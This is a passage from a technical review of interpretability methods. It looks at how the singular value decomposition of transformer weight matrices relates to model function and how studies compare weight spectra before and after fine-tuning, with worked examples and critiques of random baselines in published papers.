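Ahmad and colleagues gave every mode in the attention and MLP matrices an adjustable mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while penalising the sum of the masks, so a mask stayed high only if its mode was needed for the task. In the table, a mode counts as kept if its mask ended above 0.01. KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they are identical.

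| Task | Modes kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Years | 4.8% | 0.23 | – | – | 0.33 |

A mask of zero removes a mode only in the query-key matrices, so the results don't show that the model can do these tasks with over 90% of its modes deleted. In the value-output and MLP matrices, a mode with a mask of zero keeps running, but on activations from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. It still supplies whatever the two prompts have in common. The experiment therefore identifies the modes that carry the difference between one answer and another, which is a much narrower task than producing fluent text.

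The singular value was a poor guide to which modes the masks kept. The top mode of one head in the last layer has a singular value of 22.07 and the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "her", but its mask on the pronoun task was nearly zero. A mode in an earlier layer, ranked thirty-first in its head, has a singular value of only 4.64 but kept a mask of 1. Ahmad and colleagues also state that their masks preserve the predictions much better than keeping the largest modes does, but they give no figures for this comparison.

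Their measurements explain why the mask for "herself" fell to zero. The component of the input that this mode reads averaged 0.755 on "he" prompts and 0.774 on "she" prompts, so the mode writes nearly the same thing for both. Assuming equal numbers of each prompt, we calculate that its average squared output is about 285, of which only 0.2 varies between prompts. The top mode of another head, with a singular value of 9.15, has an average squared output of about 21, of which 18 varies, and its mask stayed at 1. Whether the mode for "herself" counts as important therefore depends on whether removing it also removes its average contribution. Its output may be steady because of how Ahmad and colleagues handled biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. They folded these into each matrix by adding an input fixed at 1, and a mode that mostly reads this input would hardly change from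 prompt to prompt.

Different modes seemed to have different functions within head 9.6, which earlier work had found to copy names. In its query-key matrix, the first mode gives a very high score to the first token of the text. The seventh separates people from actions, with average scores of +3.5 for tokens such as "Jerry" and −4.4 for tokens such as "went". The twenty-eighth picks out names, especially when they first appear. On the indirect-object task, the masks of these modes were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, so the mask rose as the singular value fell. These three modes were chosen because they were interpretable, so they can't establish a trend, but they show that a mode can be useful even if its singular value ranks low.

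The same study also shows that a mode with an obvious function isn't necessarily needed for the task. In head 9.1, one mode gave its highest score to the relevant year on 91% of prompts, yet its mask was practically zero. Another did so on 82% of prompts and had a mask of 1. Several modes in that head point to the year, so the others may well have been enough without the first.

To test whether the pronoun modes with high masks have a causal effect, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each mode's activation with its average over prompts of the opposite gender. They then repeated the test with the change in activation multiplied by a constant. The table shows the share of the model's original pronoun predictions that switched to the other pronoun.

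| Size of the change | "He" switched to "she" | "She" switched to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural size | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 times | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 times | 100% | 100% |

The top row is the informative one. These modes write directly towards pronoun tokens, and the experiment adds the change to the final vector, just before the unembedding. A large enough change towards "she" will produce "she" there whether or not the model normally relies on that direction. At natural size, the modes account for most of the model's choice of "he", but swapping them leaves nearly all of its "she" predictions unchanged. The swap still reduced the correct pronoun's average lead on "she" prompts from 2.84 to 1.01, so the modes contributed to those predictions too. A comparison with equally large changes in other directions that affect pronouns would have made this stronger evidence for the singular vectors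 in particular.

### What the largest modes carry

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) applies the same idea to MLPs. It treats each mode as a detector, which responds to an input pattern, paired with an effector, the vector the mode writes. A separate calculation then estimates how much each mode contributes directly to the model's prediction. In experiments on the GPT-2 family, the method identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than approaches that train a second network to explain the first. Xue and Andrzejak also stress that the method stays faithful to the original weights. It does, because the modes of an SVD always add up to the matrix, but the same is true of countless other ways of splitting it, so the evidence that matters is each mode's measured contribution. The method calculates these contributions separately,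 which is itself a reason not to read them off the singular values.

Manvi and Tajreen argue that the SVD of a whole matrix summarises a layer's real output badly. Their data allow a rough check of how much of that output the largest modes account for. For the MLP's down-projection and the attention-output matrix, they calculated the average share of the layer's squared output that lies along each direction, minus the share along a random direction. They compared the modes of the whole matrix with modes from separate SVDs of blocks of 512 columns. In the down-projection of layer 12, the whole-matrix modes scored 0.015 and the block modes 0.122.

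This comparison favours the blocks whether or not their directions are meaningful. At the default settings, it uses 36 directions per method. Those from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 and their average share can't exceed 0.028. Directions from different blocks can point almost the same way, so their shares can include the same part of the output many times. The block shares add up to about 4.4, so the block directions must overlap heavily.

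Ordinary SVD looks better when the whole-matrix scores are added up. If these were the 36 largest modes, as the method implies, they carried roughly 55% of the squared output in layer 12, although they make up 1.6% of the 2,304 output directions. Across the five layers with published figures, the total was about 45–60% for the down-projection. For the attention-output matrix, eight modes carried about 45–80%. Singular value therefore predicts output importance quite well at the top of the spectrum in this model. However, part of that output could be nearly constant across tokens, as it was for the "herself" mode, and one or two modes could account for much of the total.

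### When features overlap

Singular vectors may not match the features a network uses, where a feature is a direction that represents one property of the input. Singular vectors must be perpendicular, and their number is limited by the matrix's rank, which is at most 64 for a value-output matrix in GPT-2 medium. Many researchers think that language models represent far more features than they have dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, forces features to overlap. The SVD can't return a set of overlapping directions, even if the network distinguishes them clearly.

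Two features in two dimensions are enough to see the problem. Let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart, and let W have f₁ and f₂ as its rows. The first output then measures how much of f₁ the input contains, and the second does the same for f₂. Because the dot product of f₁ and f₂ is 0.5,

- WᵀW sends f₁ + f₂ to 1.5 times itself, so σ₁ = √1.5 ≈ 1.22 and v₁ points along the sum.
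- WᵀW sends f₁ − f₂ to 0.5 times itself, so σ₂ = √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and v₂ points along the difference.

Neither singular vector is a feature. The first is 30 degrees from both features, and the second is 60 degrees from f₁ and 120 degrees from f₂. If f₁ means "cat" and f₂ means "dog", the first vector would read as "pets" and the second as "cats as opposed to dogs". Both interpretations make sense, but the layer doesn't use either direction separately. Overlapping features could therefore produce a head with a broad theme in its top singular vector and contrasts in the lower ones, or one with a vector that has fire at one end and ice at the other.

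Deleting the second mode here prevents later layers from distinguishing cats from dogs, even though that mode has the smaller singular value. The input f₁ normally produces the output (1, 0.5), but without the second mode, f₁ and f₂ both produce (0.75, 0.75).

The mismatch is smaller for a feature that the layer amplifies much more than the others. Doubling the first row of W moves the top singular vector to within 7 degrees of f₁. The second singular vector has to be perpendicular to the first, so it is still 37 degrees from f₂. Adding a third feature to the original pair, at 120 degrees from f₁, makes the two singular values equal, so the SVD no longer singles out any directions.

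Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give the best reply to this objection, at least for query-key matrices. They trained a small model to learn its features and an attention head together, which let them compare the features directly with the singular vectors. In one run, 100 features shared 50 dimensions, and the head had to attend to 20 particular pairs of features, some more strongly than others. After training, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values tracked how strongly the head had to attend to each pair.

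This happened because the features that the attention head needed became perpendicular to each other and to the rest, which reduced interference. Without the head, the features spread out evenly and overlapped. Franco and colleagues also prove parts of this separately. If the features are fixed and evenly spread, and the head attends to only one pair, the top singular vectors match that pair exactly. The best features are perpendicular when the head is fixed and overlap is penalized.

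The reply depends on the head needing no more features than it has dimensions, as was true in these runs. An MLP matrix probably has to represent many more features than an attention head does, so there is less reason to expect alignment there. For real models, Franco and colleagues derive the prediction that a few singular directions should account for most of a head's attention to a given token, which they can test without knowing the features. They report that GPT-2 and Pythia behave this way. This is consistent with alignment but doesn't prove it, because something else might also concentrate the attention in a few directions.

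Researchers could add a control to most of these experiments by comparing the singular vectors with random rotations of them. They would replace the top ten output directions of a matrix with ten random perpendicular mixtures of them, and adjust the input directions so that the pieces still add up to the same matrix. Then they would repeat the labelling or train the masks again. If the mixtures are just as readable, or if each task needs just as few pieces, the evidence supports the ten-dimensional space but not the individual singular vectors within it. A random Gaussian matrix doesn't test this, because it writes into a different space. In the cat-and-dog example, one rotation of the singular vectors recovers the two features exactly.

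### Finding the parts by ablation

Like the SVD, parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but their directions need not be perpendicular, and there may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Many such sums equal the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which as few pieces as possible are necessary on any given input.

In the example, suppose that the next step subtracts 0.5 from each output and sets negative results to zero. The input f₁ then gives (0.5, 0). If W is split into one piece per feature, the "dog" piece is unnecessary on this input, because removing all or part of it doesn't change the result. But removing the SVD's second mode changes the result to (0.25, 0.25), and removing the first changes it to (0, 0), so both modes are necessary even when only one feature is present.

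Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied such a method to a whole language model. For every token, a trained function gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1. The method varies each piece's strength and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full, while a piece with importance 1 must stay at full strength. Other penalties favour low importances and pieces that few inputs need.

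The pieces have to pass this test in every combination. Suppose one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant if they were only removed together. But removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so the method counts both as important. Because it can't try every combination, it samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for others that do as much damage as possible. This search makes the method adversarial and is the main change from its predecessor.

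The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Braun and colleagues compared their pieces with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's layers using only a few active features at a time. They report that the pieces gave a better trade-off between the number active and the accuracy of the reconstruction. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to split one concept into several. Some pieces in the attention layers spanned more than one head, so a separate SVD of each head could not have found them. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit worked as expected.

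The method has several weaknesses. Gradient ascent can miss a damaging combination of removals, so a piece that seems safe to remove may still matter. The importances come from a trained function rather than from deleting each piece in turn. Two unrelated mechanisms can also combine into a single rank-one piece. One of the penalties discourages this, but Braun and colleagues say they are not confident that it is the best choice. A four-layer model is tiny by current standards. The decomposition also needs its own training run, whereas an SVD takes one standard calculation per matrix.

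An SVD gives each mode one singular value for all inputs, but parameter decomposition gives each piece a separate importance at every token. A piece that matters only for emoticons can have an importance of 1 on emoticon tokens and 0 almost everywhere else, and a single ranking of the pieces would not show this variation.

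## Comparing spectra before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. Researchers compare the SVDs of the two matrices to see what training changed, and they often find that the singular values stayed almost the same while the singular vectors rotated. Nearly any small update to a large matrix has this effect, even a random one, so the pattern alone isn't evidence of anything specific to fine-tuning. To interpret the comparison, researchers need to know what a random update of the same size would have done.

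### How far the singular values can move

For a small update ΔW, the i-th singular value σᵢ changes by approximately uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the original output and input singular vectors. This is the component of ΔW that maps vᵢ to uᵢ. The rest of ΔW has no first-order effect on σᵢ.

For an update ΔW of any size, Weyl's inequality limits the change in each singular value to at most the largest singular value of ΔW (its operator norm, or spectral norm). If that norm is 0.1, a singular value of 10 can change by at most 1%, while one of 0.01 could rise to 0.11. A plot of new singular values divided by old ones will therefore look flat at the top of the spectrum and noisy at the bottom, whatever the model learned.

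In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) compared singular values before and after fine-tuning in models trained to follow instructions or to imitate long chains of reasoning. The ratios of new to old values were nearly uniform for the main singular values and fluctuated only in the tail. Weyl's inequality explains this uniformity when the ratios are close to 1, but it doesn't explain a common ratio of, say, 1.05, which requires the update to contain a copy of the original matrix W scaled by 0.05. In the reasoning models, He and Cao report higher ratios for the attention-output matrix than for other matrices. Scale can move between the value and output matrices without changing what an attention head computes, so it would be worth checking whether their product grew as well.

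### Why the vectors turn

How far a singular vector turns depends on the gaps between singular values. For two modes i and j, let a = uⱼᵀΔWvᵢ and b = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ. These are the parts of the update that connect one mode's input direction to the other's output direction. To first order, the vectors of mode i turn towards those of mode j by an average angle, in radians, of

(a + b) / (2(σᵢ − σⱼ))

Halving the gap doubles the angle. The table shows the exact effect of adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of three diagonal matrices.

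| Original matrix | Gap | New singular values | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | 1 | 2.0001 and 0.9999 | 0.6° |
| diag(1.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.101 and 0.999 | 5.7° |
| diag(1.01, 1) | 0.01 | 1.016 and 0.994 | 31.7° |

Each row uses the same update, which has an operator norm of 0.01. In the last row, the two singular values were nearly equal before the update, so this small change was enough to mix their singular vectors. The first-order formulas are also inaccurate there, predicting no change in the singular values and a rotation of 57 degrees. When two singular values are exactly equal, rotating their left and right singular vectors together by any angle gives an equally valid SVD.

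Wedin's theorem turns this into a guarantee about whole subspaces. In the version that *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives, the relevant gap is σₖ − σₖ₊₁, between the last singular value inside the top-k group and the first one outside it. If the operator norm of ΔW is smaller than this gap, the distance between the old and new top-k subspaces is at most

√2 · ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖ΔW‖)

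For diag(2, 1) with k = 1, the bound on the sine of the angle is 0.014, and the actual sine is 0.010. For diag(1.01, 1), the gap equals the norm of the update, so the theorem gives no bound. Gaps among the top k singular values don't appear in the formula, because singular vectors that mix only with each other still span the same subspace. The bound covers the worst possible update of a given norm. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) shows that random noise added to a low-rank matrix often rotates its singular subspaces much less than the classical bounds allow.

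Large weight matrices have many nearly equal singular values. The singular values of a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix lie between 0 and 2σ̃, in the notation of the Marchenko-Pastur law, so the average gap is about 0.0005σ̃. If you add a random update with 1% of the matrix's Frobenius norm, the numbers a and b each have a typical size of 0.00016σ̃, which gives a typical turn of about 13 degrees between neighbouring modes. For a 3% update, the formula gives 39 degrees, which is too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate but still shows that neighbours mix heavily. Yet by Weyl's inequality, the 1% update changes any singular value by at most 0.02σ̃, which is 1% of the largest. Trained matrices have larger gaps at the top of the spectrum, so their leading vectors are more stable, but vectors in the crowded middle can turn a long way simply because their singular values are close together.

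### What a random update does to the spectrum

Counting matrix entries shows why singular values stay stable. Writing the update ΔW in the coordinates of W's singular vectors, as UᵀΔWV, leaves its squared size unchanged. The diagonal entries are the first-order changes in the singular values, and the off-diagonal entries affect the vectors. A random update to an m-by-n matrix spreads its squared size evenly over all mn entries. Only min(m, n) of these are on the diagonal, so their expected share is 1/max(m, n), the same count that explained Goyal and Ramkumar's result for optimiser steps. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the share is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

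*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared real updates with this baseline. It divided the squared size of the first-order changes in the singular values by the amount expected from a random update, so a random update scores 1 on average. The main example was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The average score for each type of matrix was between 1.02 and 1.35, so RL changed the singular values slightly more than a random update of the same size would have.

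This result undercuts an earlier explanation of the same stability. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) claimed that the geometry of a pretrained model steers RL updates into directions that preserve the spectrum. The later paper, which also has Hanqing Zhu as first author, finds no strong suppression of spectral change beyond the random baseline. RL could still favour particular directions when it rotates the singular vectors, but this score doesn't measure that.

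The same model had previously gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers. That update scored between 89 and 1,364, which means the singular values changed far more than a random update would explain. The SFT update therefore had structure, but the structure could be as simple as some rescaling of W by a constant, which changes only the singular values. If rescaling makes up only 10% of the squared size of an update to a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix and the rest is random, the score is about 155. Weight decay alone can produce such rescaling, regardless of the training examples.

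The baseline also applies to summary measures such as effective rank. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, used seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models to re-examine a claim that post-training must be superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weights. The updates had norms of 1% to 13% of the weights' norm. Real updates and random ones of the same norm both changed the effective rank by 0.5% or less. The random updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones, so the real updates had some structure, which was visible only in this comparison.

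Altaf also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B solved 59.5% of the problems, and the instruction-tuned version solved 64.5%. Adding a random update with the same norm as the fine-tuning update reduced the base model's accuracy to between 4% and 5%. A update with the same singular values as the fine-tuning update, but random directions, reduced it to 5.8%. The effective rank of the weights changed by about 0.5% in the models with random updates and by 0.13% in the instruction-tuned model. The spectrum can therefore stay almost the same whether an update improves the model or ruins it.

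### Why input and output vectors turn together

He and Cao also found that when fine-tuning rotated a matrix's output vectors, it rotated the input vectors in almost the same way. This looks harder to explain by chance than the first regularity. They conclude that the shared rotation encodes the core of what the model learned in post-training.

The formula for turning suggests a simpler explanation. To first order, the turn of uᵢ towards uⱼ differs from the turn of vᵢ towards vⱼ by (a − b)/(σᵢ + σⱼ). This difference is divided by the sum of the two singular values, while the shared turn is divided by the gap between them. For singular values of 1.01 and 1, a random update typically produces a shared turn about 100 times as large as the difference. Nearby modes turn together under any small update, although in a rectangular matrix the vectors on the longer side can also turn towards directions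 that the matrix didn't use before.

He and Cao's main baseline does not rule this out. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its fine-tuned versions and, as a baseline, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model of the same shape. In the baseline comparison, the two sides did not turn together. But Altaf found that the difference between these two pretrained models is about as large as the weights themselves, so the result may show only that the difference was too large for the small-update formula. A random update with the same norm as the fine-tuning update would be a better baseline.

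He and Cao also tested whether the model depends on the pairing. In every attention matrix, they combined the fine-tuned vectors on one side with the original vectors on the other. Accuracy fell to 0% on all four benchmarks. When they rotated the original vectors in the same way as those on the other side, the instruction-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K recovered to 84.5%, compared with 85.1% before the edit.

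Breaking the pairs can do a lot of damage, as the near-tie in the table shows. For diag(1.01, 1), combining the new output vectors and singular values with the old input vectors gives a matrix that differs from the original by 0.78 in Frobenius norm, whereas the actual update had a norm of only 0.014. The edit is 55 times as large as the update it was supposed to analyze, so a collapse doesn't show that the rotation carried anything meaningful. Mismatched signs can cause similar damage. Flipping uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so two separate decompositions may choose opposite signs, and combining a vector from each then reverses the mode. The rotation that He and Cao used for the repair would also correct any mismatched signs.

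### Three ways to measure the turning

The most direct measure of how far fine-tuning turns a singular vector is the absolute cosine between the old and new vectors of the same rank. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, applied it mainly to the top 30 vectors of language and vision models and found that these stayed close to their original directions. This was mainly because the updates were small. The top vector turned less when the largest singular value of the update ΔW was smaller relative to that of the original matrix W. In a few matrices the two values were about equal, but the top vector still barely turned because the update pointed along the same direction. Such an update changes the singular value without turning the vector.

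Yu and colleagues argue that the stability reflects useful structure, because fine-tuning on random labels turned the vectors much further. But their own finding about update size suggests another explanation, which is that memorising random labels may well take a larger update. Comparing runs with equal update norms would be more convincing. They also replaced fine-tuned singular vectors with the pretrained ones and saw almost no loss of performance, while random replacements seriously damaged it. But restoring vectors that have barely turned changes the weights far less than inserting random ones, so the difference in damage doesn't by itself show that the pretrained vectors are special.

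The cosine between singular vectors of the same rank before and after fine-tuning can also fall when the directions themselves haven't changed. For example, adding 0.02 to the second diagonal entry of diag(1.01, 1) gives diag(1.01, 1.02). The two singular vectors keep their directions but swap ranks, so both cosines fall from 1 to 0.

Searching for the best match across all ranks fixes this. For each new vector, you take its largest cosine with any original vector, which is 1 for both modes in the example. An intruder dimension, a high-ranking new vector that is nearly orthogonal to every original one, would have a very low best match. The search also raises the value expected by chance. Two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, but the best of 4,096 matches is about 0.06. Mixing can also lower the best match. If the update evenly mixes 16 vectors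 with nearly equal singular values, each new vector's best match is only 0.25, although the 16 vectors still span the same subspace.

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to vector cosines for a different reason. Reordering a network's hidden units, with matching changes in the next layer, leaves its function unchanged but changes the cosines. They propose measuring how much of a new vector lies in the space spanned by the original matrix's main output vectors. Mixing within that space doesn't affect this measure, but reordering the hidden units of only one of the two models can still move a vector out of the space. The objection hardly matters when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because ordinary fine-tuning has no tendency to reorder the hidden units, but it is more serious for models trained separately.

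### Principal angles and their baseline

Principal angles compare two subspaces. To calculate them for the top k output directions, you put the k vectors from before fine-tuning in the columns of a matrix Uₖ and the k vectors from after in the columns of Uₖ′. The singular values of UₖᵀUₖ′ are the cosines of the angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

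Principal angles are sorted from smallest to largest, so the i-th angle does not measure how far the i-th singular vector turned. Suppose fine-tuning turns the strongest of three modes by 60 degrees, out of the original three-dimensional subspace, and leaves the other two alone. The principal angles are 0, 0 and 60 degrees. Someone who reads the horizontal axis as singular-value rank would wrongly conclude that the two strongest modes stayed put and the third one turned. The appendix of *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) invites this reading by describing the angles as the tilt between corresponding singular vectors. Sorting also makes every curve of principal angles rise, so the rise alone is not evidence about which modes turned.

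Principal angles between unrelated subspaces are not all close to 90 degrees either. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived their distribution for two random subspaces in a high-dimensional space. When both have k of n dimensions and a = k/n is at most one half, the angles fill the range from

arccos(2√(a(1 − a)))

up to 90 degrees. For k = 512 and n = 3,584, a is 1/7 and the lower end is about 46 degrees. With half of all dimensions, the angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. The table gives the lower end for subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space.

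| Dimensions in each subspace | Smallest angle expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 16 | 83° |
| 64 | 76° |
| 256 | 61° |
| 1,024 | 30° |
| 2,048 | 0° |

Aubrun's theorem describes the distribution of angles as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a few angles below the lower end of the range. Statisticians have shown, however, that the smallest angle approaches that end as the dimensions grow. They proved this for the canonical correlations between two sets of variables, which are the cosines of principal angles, so the largest correlations correspond to the smallest angles. The review *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) describes the limit for the largest correlations and traces its first proof to *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008).

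Two k-dimensional subspaces must share some directions if k is more than half the dimension of the full space. In a 4,096-dimensional space, at least 1,904 of the principal angles between two 3,000-dimensional subspaces are zero. If you keep every singular vector of a square matrix, both subspaces are the whole space, so all the angles are zero however much the individual vectors turned.

An angle well below the random-subspace baseline shows only that the two matrices are related, which we already know when one started as a copy of the other. To tell whether fine-tuning turned a subspace unusually far or unusually little, we need to compare the angle with the random-update baseline.

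The choice of k affects the largest angles most. If an update swaps the order of modes 512 and 513 without rotating either, the largest principal angle between the top-512 subspaces is 90 degrees and all the others are zero. The mean angle is much less sensitive to this swap, at only 0.18 degrees. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) plots the mean angle against k, so each point describes the subspace of the strongest k modes.

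### Measuring the update itself

The weight change ΔW has its own SVD, and a few of its singular values can be much larger than the rest even if the spectrum of W + ΔW looks unchanged. Interpreting the spectrum of ΔW also requires a random baseline. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and calculated several measures of the rank of ΔW, each as a fraction of the maximum. His random baseline was the difference between two untrained copies of the model.

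| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Random baseline | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.846 |
| Modes needed for 90% of the squared norm | 0.541 | 0.716 | 0.590 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 0.178 |

The update has 97% of full rank, compared with 99.6% for noise, so by this measure it looks almost random. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, so it falls when one direction dominates. By stable rank, the update is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise. Both results are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Reporting the 97% without the figure for noise or any measure of the top directions is misleading.

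An update can beat the noise baseline without being meaningful. The most concentrated updates in Altaf's experiments came from training on text with scrambled word order. He also trained a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, then repeated the training after swapping the two answers in a random half of the pairs. The second model learned no preference, but its update had nearly the same stable rank, 0.055 compared with 0.053. To attribute a spectral pattern to what a model learned, you need to compare it with the result of the same kind of training without that content.

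### A procedure for comparing two checkpoints

The first step is to measure the relative size of the update, which is the Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by that of W. If it is near 1, as it was for the specialised mathematics and coding models that Altaf tested, the first-order formulas don't apply. Another early check is whether one checkpoint was fine-tuned from the other, because the difference between unrelated checkpoints can look like a fine-tuning update. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, which means the weights were unrelated. Their difference still had a stable rank of 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the update from the correct base.

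Very small updates are hard to analyze because of rounding. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with about three significant decimal digits, which rounds away tiny changes. *The Path Not Taken* found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged at this precision in one set of RL-trained models. Altaf simulated the rounding error for the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B and found that only 3% of the update's singular values exceeded the largest that rounding alone could produce. The rest can't be distinguished from rounding error by size, so they can't support any conclusion about training.

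The next step is to compare the operator norm of ΔW with the gaps between W's singular values. An individual singular vector is worth following only if the gap to each neighbouring singular value is clearly larger than this norm, which may be true of a handful at the top. For the rest, it is better to compare subspaces, preferably using the mean principal angle at many values of k. For a close look at a single k, it is best to choose one with a large gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values.

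Repeating the measurements of singular-value changes and angles with a random update gives a baseline. This update is a Gaussian matrix with the same shape and Frobenius norm as ΔW, added to W in place of ΔW. Several draws show how much the baseline varies. If the real and random updates both change the singular values by 0.1%, training had no special tendency to preserve the spectrum. A second baseline, with the singular values of ΔW but random singular vectors, shows whether the concentration of the update in a few directions explains the result.

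The last step is to test the interpretation on the running model. One can test the claim that the changes in the singular values don't matter by restoring the original singular values while keeping the fine-tuned singular vectors. Zhu, Cong and colleagues did this with their RL-trained model, and it kept most of its gains. By their figures, though, the edit changed the weights by only about 0.01% of their norm, compared with roughly 0.3% for the whole RL update, so a large effect would have been surprising. The test is more informative when fine-tuning has changed the singular values a lot. It also needs a random edit of the same norm as a control.

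The outcome can also depend on the test. He and Cao replaced the singular values of a reasoning model with a rescaled copy of the original ones, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.9% to 69.5%. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens and report that this kind of scaling affects answer length, so the edited model may just have finished more of its answers. In Altaf's experiment, the random update wiped out the model's arithmetic, but the real update looks more destructive when measured only by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 18.1 to 33.1 after the random update and to 50.1 after the real one, because an instruction-tuned model no longer predicts plain text well.

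## Judging a published case: supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

Jin and colleagues described singular values as the importance of a network's modes, then reported that fine-tuning hardly changes them. They posted the work in August 2025 as a draft that still contained notes to themselves, and later expanded it into *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. The paper claims that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first improves and then erodes a model's accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, which differ from the training data in a known way, and that reinforcement learning (RL) restores much of what was lost. It also claims that both changes go with rotations of the singular vectors while the singular values stay the same. The accuracy results are fairly convincing for one of the two models. The claim about rotation is much weaker, because its main experiment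 would have given nearly the same result for any small update.

### A card game with a changed rule

Jin and colleagues trained all the weights of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and the 11-billion-parameter vision version of LLaMA-3.2, to play a card game. The model gets four cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's number once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. For the cards 1, 3, king and 6, a correct answer is 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 in training and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 in the test.

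The table gives OOD accuracy from the draft, with the number of correct answers out of 234 in brackets.

| Stage | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint during SFT | 17.5% (41) | 19.7% (46) |
| End of SFT | 9.0% (21) | 17.1% (40) |
| After RL | 15.4% (36) | 19.7% (46) |

LLaMA lost 20 correct answers in the later part of SFT, and RL restored 15 of them. Its accuracy under the training rule rose throughout SFT, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the decline.

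The early rise in OOD accuracy came partly from the model learning the answer format. At checkpoint 10, about 80% of attempts had an invalid format and the model solved none of the problems. By checkpoint 50, format errors had almost disappeared and accuracy was 12.4%. So "forgetting" here means losing an ability that the model could show only after some SFT.

For LLaMA, RL raised OOD accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, because RL learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers. At these checkpoints, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems, so RL had plenty of both.

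They also tested a more ordinary pipeline, with SFT on worked mathematics solutions followed by RL on mathematics problems. Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six OOD benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and recovered to 54.6 after RL. The 3-billion-parameter version's average fell from 46.4 to 42.0, then rose to 43.6. Both models scored highest before any SFT, so this test repeats the fall and partial recovery but not the early peak.

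### How much could be chance

With 234 problems and a true accuracy near 17%, the standard error of a score is about 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is roughly 3 to 3.6 points if their errors are independent. LLaMA's fall of 8.5 points is 2.7 standard errors, and its recovery of 6.4 points is 2.1. Qwen's fall and recovery were 2.6 points each, or 0.7 standard errors.

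A paired comparison on the same problems could be more sensitive, but the totals aren't enough to make one. If Qwen gained six correct answers after RL and lost none, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03). If it gained 20 and lost 14, the net gain would also be six, but chance could easily explain it.

The revised paper has better evidence for Qwen, from a sweep that started RL at 16 SFT checkpoints. The RL algorithm in this sweep was GRPO, whereas the main experiments used PPO. OOD accuracy rose by 1.3 to 5.6 points at all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100 and fell at the other eight. No single gain is convincing, but eight in a row are hard to attribute to chance. The forgetting is less clear. Qwen's score before RL was 19.7% at checkpoint 100, 12.0% at checkpoint 900 and 18.0% at checkpoint 1,300, which looks more like fluctuation than steady loss. At checkpoint 800, the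 score before RL was 14.1% in this sweep and 17.1% in the draft, a 3-point difference that is larger than the draft's 2.6-point recovery.

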